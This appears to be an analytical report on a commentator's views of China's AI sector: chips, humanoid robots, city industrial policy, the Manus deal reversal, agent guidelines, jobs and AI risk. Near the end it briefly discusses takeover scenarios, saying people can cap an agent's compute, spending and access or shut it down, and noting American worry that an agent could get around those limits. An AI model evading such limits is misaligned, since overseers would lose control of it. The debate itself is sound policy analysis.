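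China is catching up in memory. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor to feed it data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, counting only the memory that Chinese factories make for Huawei. But over the same two years, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine times.

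Huawei's most encouraging result is in inference, which means running finished models. In *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, Downing (2026) reported on 7 December that M4 produced 1,589 tokens per second per chip, which MiniMax said equalled rival models on Nvidia's GB300. This is less surprising than it sounds because a chip must reread much of the model from memory to write each new token, so memory speed often matters more than raw calculation. Huawei's 950DT has half the memory speed of Nvidia's B300, and Epoch AI assumes it costs about half as much.

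However, MiniMax's claim compares different models on different chips, so an efficient model could account for much of the result. Software also affects speed. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia hardware produced either 1,920 or 9,228 tokens per second per chip, depending on the program that ran the model. Still, MiniMax's result adds to the evidence from DeepSeek V4 that Huawei's chips can serve large models to customers.

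Training new models on Huawei's Ascend chips is harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. At WAIC 2026, Asia Society's contributors heard that Chinese labs still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia chips outside China, although Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend. To compensate, Huawei connects more chips together, up to 8,192 in its Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Paul Triolo, one of the contributors, thought the system "could be a game changer" once leading developers had tested it. Huawei has not published the figures on communication within the system that outsiders would need to judge it.

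The chip shortage is probably one reason China finds electricity for AI a "solved problem", since it has so few chips to power. At CloudMatrix's level of efficiency, all the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would together draw less than 2 GW before cooling, which is under half a percent of the capacity China added in 2024. Chinese companies also use Nvidia and other domestic chips, so the real demand is higher.

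### Robots that are not ready

Ma thinks China is much better placed in robotics because of the "closed loop" around its robots, not their quality. She was impressed on the April trips that factories, suppliers, customers, investors and local governments were all working towards the same goal, but she came back less convinced that humanoids would soon help around the house. Companies already sell and rent out humanoids, and she expects the companies to learn from every robot they place, even when it does little useful work.

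So far, the robots are mostly good at moving. The best ones recover when someone pushes them, and EngineAI's PM-01 learned a cartwheel from videos with less than ten hours of computing. Ma expects factories to use robots before households do, because a factory owner has a budget and can rearrange the building. She also expects robotic hands to come into use before whole robot bodies. Manufacturers with short, changing orders need production lines that can switch between products, and today they often hire people to make this possible. A good robotic hand attached to an ordinary industrial arm could do some of that work. LinkerBot, which makes only hands, was reportedly seeking a valuation of $6 billion.

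Liuzhou, a car-making city in the southern region of Guangxi, is Ma's main example of the role of local government. It attracted UBTech, a listed robot maker that sold more than 1,000 humanoids in 2025. The city pays for a centre where people guide UBTech's robots through factory tasks to produce training data, and government-linked funds own part of the company. Each task takes about 200 to 300 hours of demonstration, or five to seven weeks of one person's full-time work, and many of the recorded movements are useless. The city plans to sell the data to other robot companies. When Ma asked whether data from one company's robots would work on another's, her hosts seemed to think somebody could solve that later.

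Putting off this question matters because the data has little resale value if it doesn't transfer. Ma also acknowledges "some round-tripping" in Liuzhou, where public money comes back as business for a company the city partly owns. UBTech's growth is therefore weaker evidence of demand than the same growth from unconnected customers would be.

### Cities as builders of industries

Liuzhou's investment in UBTech is also a response to new rules. Under "anti-involution" policies, which aim to curb destructive competition, cities need legal authorisation or approval from higher authorities before they offer a company selective tax rebates, subsidies or cheap land. They can still buy shares, so more of their support now comes as investment. Ma thinks the rules narrow the gap between rich and poor cities a little, since all cities can offer fewer inducements. Public investment also brings pressure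 to preserve the money, which pushes companies to find paying customers early. She believes this push is coming too soon for humanoid robots.

Cities also help startups in other ways. Ma described cities to Leong as service providers for startups, and Asia Society lists office space, some computing capacity and access to local leaders, which is valued most. Those leaders have an incentive to help because their superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. Some companies with plans abroad would rather not have the government as a shareholder, since foreign customers and regulators may object.

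Ma cites Liyang, a county-level city of about 800,000 people in Jiangsu province, as a place where this approach has worked. More than a decade ago its government decided to move from tourism and farming into industry, and won a large plant from the battery maker CATL. It also agreed to help CATL's suppliers relocate, so companies could buy most of what they needed within a few hundred kilometres. Liyang now has over 100 battery companies and makes about 5% of the world's batteries for vehicles and power storage.

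Under its latest programme, "1220", the city promises to register a business in one working day, complete a property transaction in two and issue a construction permit in twenty. Neighbouring counties want the same industries, so they compete on how fast they can prepare land, connect utilities and find workers. Ma considers this more important than subsidies. She reports that Chinese suppliers won some projects on speed alone, delivering in months what foreign competitors would have taken years to supply.

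The "1220" numbers are targets, and Ma doesn't report how often the city meets them. Her group visited Liyang, where a bet on batteries had succeeded. She mentions that several counties made similar bets but not how the others did. Without any failures for comparison, it is hard to say how much of Liyang's success came from good administration and how much from attracting CATL. Ma writes that most manufacturers work on thin margins, and that CATL is one of the few to have grown big and inventive enough to earn more. One member of her group wrote afterwards that he didn't know whether Chinese manufacturers would ever make money, but that he no longer wanted to invest in manufacturing anywhere else.

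Liyang is also an imperfect precedent for Liuzhou, because battery makers could sell to electric-car companies that knew what they needed, while humanoid makers are still looking for work their robots can do. Ma responds that the goal is at least clear. A machine that improves manufacturing is much easier to explain to a Chinese investor than the undefined research behind ChatGPT, which is better suited to American risk capital. But a clear goal can attract too many companies. At WAIC 2026, participants told Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin that robotics was already in involution and that they expected consolidation within one to two years.

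Ma acknowledges the waste and hype, and at the end of her newsletter she questions the human-guided data collection she watched in Liuzhou. The Nvidia researcher Jim Fan has more or less declared the method obsolete because simulation, video and generated data look far more effective. Ma agrees and thinks some of the centres may prove wasteful. Liuzhou could then lose both the jobs and the data it hoped to sell.

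She thinks the wider system would adjust, because cities and investors are afraid of missing another industry as big as electric cars and will move their money to whatever works. They may well do so, but simulation and generated data need a lot of compute, which a city cannot provide by offering factory space and willing workers. Graylin thinks China's lead in robot hardware is durable and its weakness is in software and training, the areas most exposed to American limits on compute. If Ma and Fan are right about the method, progress in robots will depend less on places like Liuzhou and more on the chips that China lacks.

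## Her views on government policy, jobs and the risks of AI

### What Beijing wants from AI

Ma told Leong in October 2026 that the Chinese government wants the best outcome for society. By this she meant that good technology should survive, spread widely and keep getting cheaper, and that it should run on Chinese chips and software so that foreigners cannot interfere with it. She doesn't believe the government is trying to build an AI company worth trillions of dollars. It lets the market pick winners, but it can prepare a market early. One of Ma's examples is that China works out insurance prices for brain-computer interfaces before companies ship them.

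The July 2026 article on WAIC that Ma co-signed with Tech Buzz China describes a similar strategy in more detail. It argues that China increasingly judges its progress by the whole industrial system. A frontier model is one input to that system, and China hopes to combine five existing strengths:

| What China needs | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Products that put AI to use | Robots and the factories that make them |
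| Capacity to run AI | Power plants and data centres |
| Less dependence on foreign technology | Domestic chips linked into large systems |
| Widespread adoption | Open-weight models and low prices |
| Customers | State purchasing, technical standards, foreign partnerships |

At the conference, Shanghai announced 32 major AI projects with planned investment of more than 40.9 billion yuan (about $6 billion), and the telecom company China Unicom promised another 25 billion yuan for computing and applications in the city. Announcements at a showcase event like this are better evidence of the government's goals than of what will be built.

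Chinese policy documents support Ma on both the spread of AI and self-reliance. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan. It aims for more than 70% penetration of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, which summarises an analysis by the business magazine Caixin. The industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other government bodies drew up a separate plan for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). ETO's digest of Chinese technology news, *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), includes a report that the government will spend two trillion yuan (about $290 billion) on national computing infrastructure and require 80% domestic sourcing.

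These aims can conflict. The same digest reports that large Chinese technology companies increasingly buy export-controlled Nvidia chips directly, presumably because they want more computing power now than domestic suppliers can offer. Low prices help AI spread but leave labs with less money to survive on. Official support also does not always favour the best technology. ETO lists a report that local governments and companies gamed the permit system in silicon carbide, a material for power chips, which left China with too many low-end products and too few high-end ones.

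Ma's October account also leaves out control, which other specialists emphasise. Five specialists discussed President Xi Jinping's WAIC 2026 keynote speech in DigiChina's *Forum*. One of them, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, wrote that the Communist Party supports AI on condition that it stays firmly under human control. In Chinese policy, "control" can mean a preference for domestic technology, which Ma mentions, but also cybersecurity or political control.

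The other is influence abroad. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on its technology. The scholar Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, urges China to use open-source technology and low prices to create this dependence. Ma's July article lists foreign partnerships among China's strengths, so it is a fuller guide to Beijing's aims than her October summary.

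Semafor's opinion column *What China's biggest entrepreneurs don't get* suggests another, less generous explanation for why Beijing might not want an AI giant. It argues that the Party has turned on founders who "grew too rich and independent", and that the state runs almost all the top venture funds and expects startups to join a national effort against American technology. Ma and the columnist would both predict many competing companies with no dominant one, but they differ on how free those companies are to choose their own path.

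### The Manus order and the rules for agents

Butterfly Effect is an example of what can happen when a successful startup tries to leave China. It makes Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. The company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025, and Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. Meta bought the company in December for $2 billion.

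On 27 April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered the two companies to undo the deal. According to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the law firm O'Melveny, this was the first time China had used its security-review rules for foreign investment to reverse a completed purchase. The one-sentence order gave no reasons. It referred to the Manus "project" instead of a legal entity, which the lawyers took as a sign that moving a company's headquarters abroad does not put it beyond Beijing's reach.

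Ma discussed the case a week later with Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute on the BBC podcast episode *Can China reverse a billion-dollar tech deal?* and also spoke to Analytics India Magazine. She mentions both interviews in her newsletter but gives no opinion there on the order.

Later events fit her account of Beijing's aims fairly well. In August, Manus told users it would delete some data created since Meta's purchase, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Tencent and other former shareholders then bought the company back, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). By October, Manus had raised $500 million. The technology survived, and an American company no longer owned it. But the Semafor columnist could cite the same events, because the founders had chosen a buyer and the government overruled them.

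The order may also worsen the shortage of risk capital that Ma has described, because investors in uncertain research usually get their money back when a startup is sold or goes public. O'Melveny's lawyers expect the order to discourage foreign purchases of AI companies with Chinese origins. Beijing had recently barred ByteDance and Moonshot from taking American capital without approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *China's Meta Backlash Renders Manus Model 'Officially Dead'* (2026), and had made it harder for offshore Chinese companies to list. With fewer buyers and sources of money, risky ideas will probably be harder to fund.

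Ma's newsletter gives China's guidelines for AI agents even less space, mentioning their release in a single line. Three government agencies issued them on 8 May 2026. The guidelines identify 19 uses to promote, from scientific research to social governance, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

The guidelines call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those the agent may make alone. In every case the user keeps the right to know and the final say. In sensitive fields, regulators will decide where companies may use agents and can require registration, testing and recalls. For entertainment and office work, companies will mostly assess themselves. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), a translation with commentary,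 sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

Much of this matches the priorities Ma describes. The agencies want agents to be used throughout the economy and to work with domestic operating systems and open-source chips. But they also want agents to follow "mainstream societal values", and the intended uses include public security and guiding public opinion. Political control is therefore part of the plan for spreading AI, which a reader would not expect from Ma's description of a government seeking the best outcome for society.

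### Anxiety about jobs, but little anger

After her April 2026 trips, Ma wrote that China had AI anxiety "but not much yet AI anger". People worried about their jobs, their skills and whether their children were studying the right subjects. But they seldom described AI as theft, an existential evil or a crime against the environment, descriptions she often hears from Americans. She added that China has no power crisis to agitate people further.

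This impression comes from trips on which her groups mostly visited companies, where people have good reasons to welcome the technology, and she cites no survey to support it. Someone who had lost a job to the technology would be unlikely to attend those meetings, and Chinese people angry about something the government promotes may not say so to a group of foreign investors.

The magazine article *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026) describes ten professionals in their twenties who met one evening in May in a living room near Hangzhou to learn to build websites and apps with AI. They first had to get around OpenAI's block on users in China. Their generation faces 18.9% unemployment, and some of them describe themselves as "one-person companies". The scene supports Ma's point that people respond to the worry by trying to keep up, though people who study AI in their free time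 are not the ones most likely to resent it.

Di is more worried about what comes later. He expects AI to cause unemployment, deepen inequality and lead to social conflict, and he thinks countries will need adaptable institutions to manage the change. Ma's use of "yet" does not rule this out.

Ma argues that the politics of automation differ by sector. She thinks Chinese people will accept it more easily in factories, because few people, especially young people, want to do repetitive factory work forever and the workforce is already shifting towards services. Service and gig work employs 240 million people by some estimates, and people who lose other jobs can fall back on it. Driving is an important part of that fallback, so robotaxis threaten jobs that laid-off workers might have taken next. She expects China to adopt AI quickly overall but to be more careful where it would remove jobs of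 last resort.

This is plausible, but the two kinds of work are connected. If factories replace people faster, more of those people will need to drive or deliver for a living, and robotaxis will become harder to accept. Even if young people don't want factory jobs, a 50-year-old worker may want to keep one.

The politics of using humanoid robots in factories haven't been tested much so far either. The robots Ma saw working at WAIC in July were slow and could do only narrow tasks in carefully arranged settings. Nearly three-quarters of the industry participants in the Shenzhen Robotics Association's survey said the main difficulty was combining hardware with AI models. Workers may react differently once the robots can do more of their work.

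As a sign of official caution, Ma cites a recent court ruling that companies cannot simply dismiss people because AI would cut costs. She was probably referring to a Hangzhou ruling, which ETO summarises as requiring employers to offer training, reasonable reassignment and compensation before AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts.

The ruling supports her view that the authorities worry about job losses, but it is weaker evidence for her argument about sectors. It concerns employees in general and may not protect the group she considers most sensitive, since drivers who find work through an app often have no employment contract. The industry ministry's plan for AI in manufacturing is better evidence for what she says about factories, but she names no rule or decision that has slowed robotaxis.

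Ma accepts that "technological progress inevitably leaves some people behind". She sees the public factory tours and exhibition halls as part of the answer. These might make people more willing to accept automation, but they do not replace lost income. She doesn't discuss what the people left behind should receive, a question the Hangzhou court began to answer.

### From the 2049 report to defensive accelerationism

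Ma's first long piece on the distant future of AI was mostly a summary of what other people thought. In December 2025, scientists and research institutions presented a report on technology in 2049 at a forum in Tengchong, in the southwestern province of Yunnan. Ma condensed its 91 pages in *What Chinese Scientists Think the World Could Look Like By 2049*. The forecasts for AI run as follows:

| Year | Forecast |
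|---|---|
| 2030 | Early AGI prototypes, built into the work of core industries |
| 2035 | AI that can partly improve itself; major changes in employment |
| 2049 | Superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the human brain |

The contributors expect superintelligence to strengthen human thinking and creativity, partly through brain-computer interfaces. They also argue that AI will not learn to improve itself from digital data alone, and that it will need a body so it can explore, feel force and temperature, and learn by trial and error. That would give robots a much larger role than helping in factories.

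Ma was most struck by how little hesitation the contributors showed. They name superintelligence and advanced gene editing directly but spend little time on whether anyone should pursue them, and they do not call for a pause. They are concerned with dignity, privacy, inclusion and the purpose of the technology. Ma thought they assumed that these capabilities would keep advancing, which left only the question of how to guide them. She did not say whether she agreed. She noted that they never define the "good" in "technology for good" very precisely, and advised reading the report with "interest, skepticism, and restraint".

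She also warned that the report represented one group of contributors, not an official position. The group included research arms of Huawei, Tencent and China Mobile, as well as Shanghai AI Laboratory and a state power company, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). Some of these organisations sell the technologies in the forecast, so their confidence may reflect the views of Chinese industry more than those of Chinese scientists in general.

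A month later, in January 2026, Ma sounded less comfortable, calling the speed of AI progress "quite unsettling". She was also unsure about a claim by Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, that AGI exists to replace human labour. If Tang is right, her distinction between factory work and driving will only hold for a while, because AGI would eventually threaten the fallback jobs too.

By October she was describing herself to Leong as a techno-optimist. A quiz from an American group had just classed her as a defensive accelerationist, someone who wants technology to advance quickly, with priority for technologies that protect against harm. Ma said this "apparently" meant that she was for acceleration, but not because she thought AI would take over and destroy the world. She expected AI to be far more useful for defence against "bad actors" and for solving other problems.

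The label is only a rough guide to her views, since it came from a quiz and she explained it in a few sentences. It suggests that she would oppose a general pause in AI development and that she worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting against people. Her unease in January is compatible with this, since she could find the pace unsettling and still expect good results.

But defensive accelerationism depends on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do, and she gave no reason to expect that. The same model might help one person repair a security flaw and another exploit it. She also did not say which protective technologies should come first, or who should hold back dangerous ones that companies want to build. Without those answers, her position is hard to tell apart from ordinary optimism about technology.

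Some Chinese experts make an argument that would support her doubts about an AI takeover. Geopolitechs reports that many of them think such scenarios wrongly assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. They say people can limit its computing power, its spending and its access to other systems, or shut it down. That is reasonable as long as whoever runs the agent keeps those limits in place and the agent cannot get around them, but American experts worry that an agent could.

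The Chinese government's language on this subject changed during 2026. Arcesati said Xi's WAIC speech contained his first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI, though she was not sure he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and linked it to Chinese models approaching the frontier. Ma organised her article on the same conference around the five needs in the first table above, none of which concerns safety.

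Ma does not appear to have commented publicly on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Her remark to Leong about AI taking over seems to be her only comment on catastrophic risk. She also appears to have said nothing about the safety of open-weight models, which is more surprising because she writes so much about the Chinese labs that release them. A lab cannot take back a model's parameters once it has published them, and anyone who downloads the model can decide which limits to keep.

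Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, thinks the risks of releasing open models grow as the models become more powerful. Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI in his speech but also called for new laws, risk monitoring and emergency procedures. Schaefer expects this to bring more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Such rules could slow the spread of cheap AI that Ma welcomes, but they could also provide some of the protection that defensive accelerationists favor.
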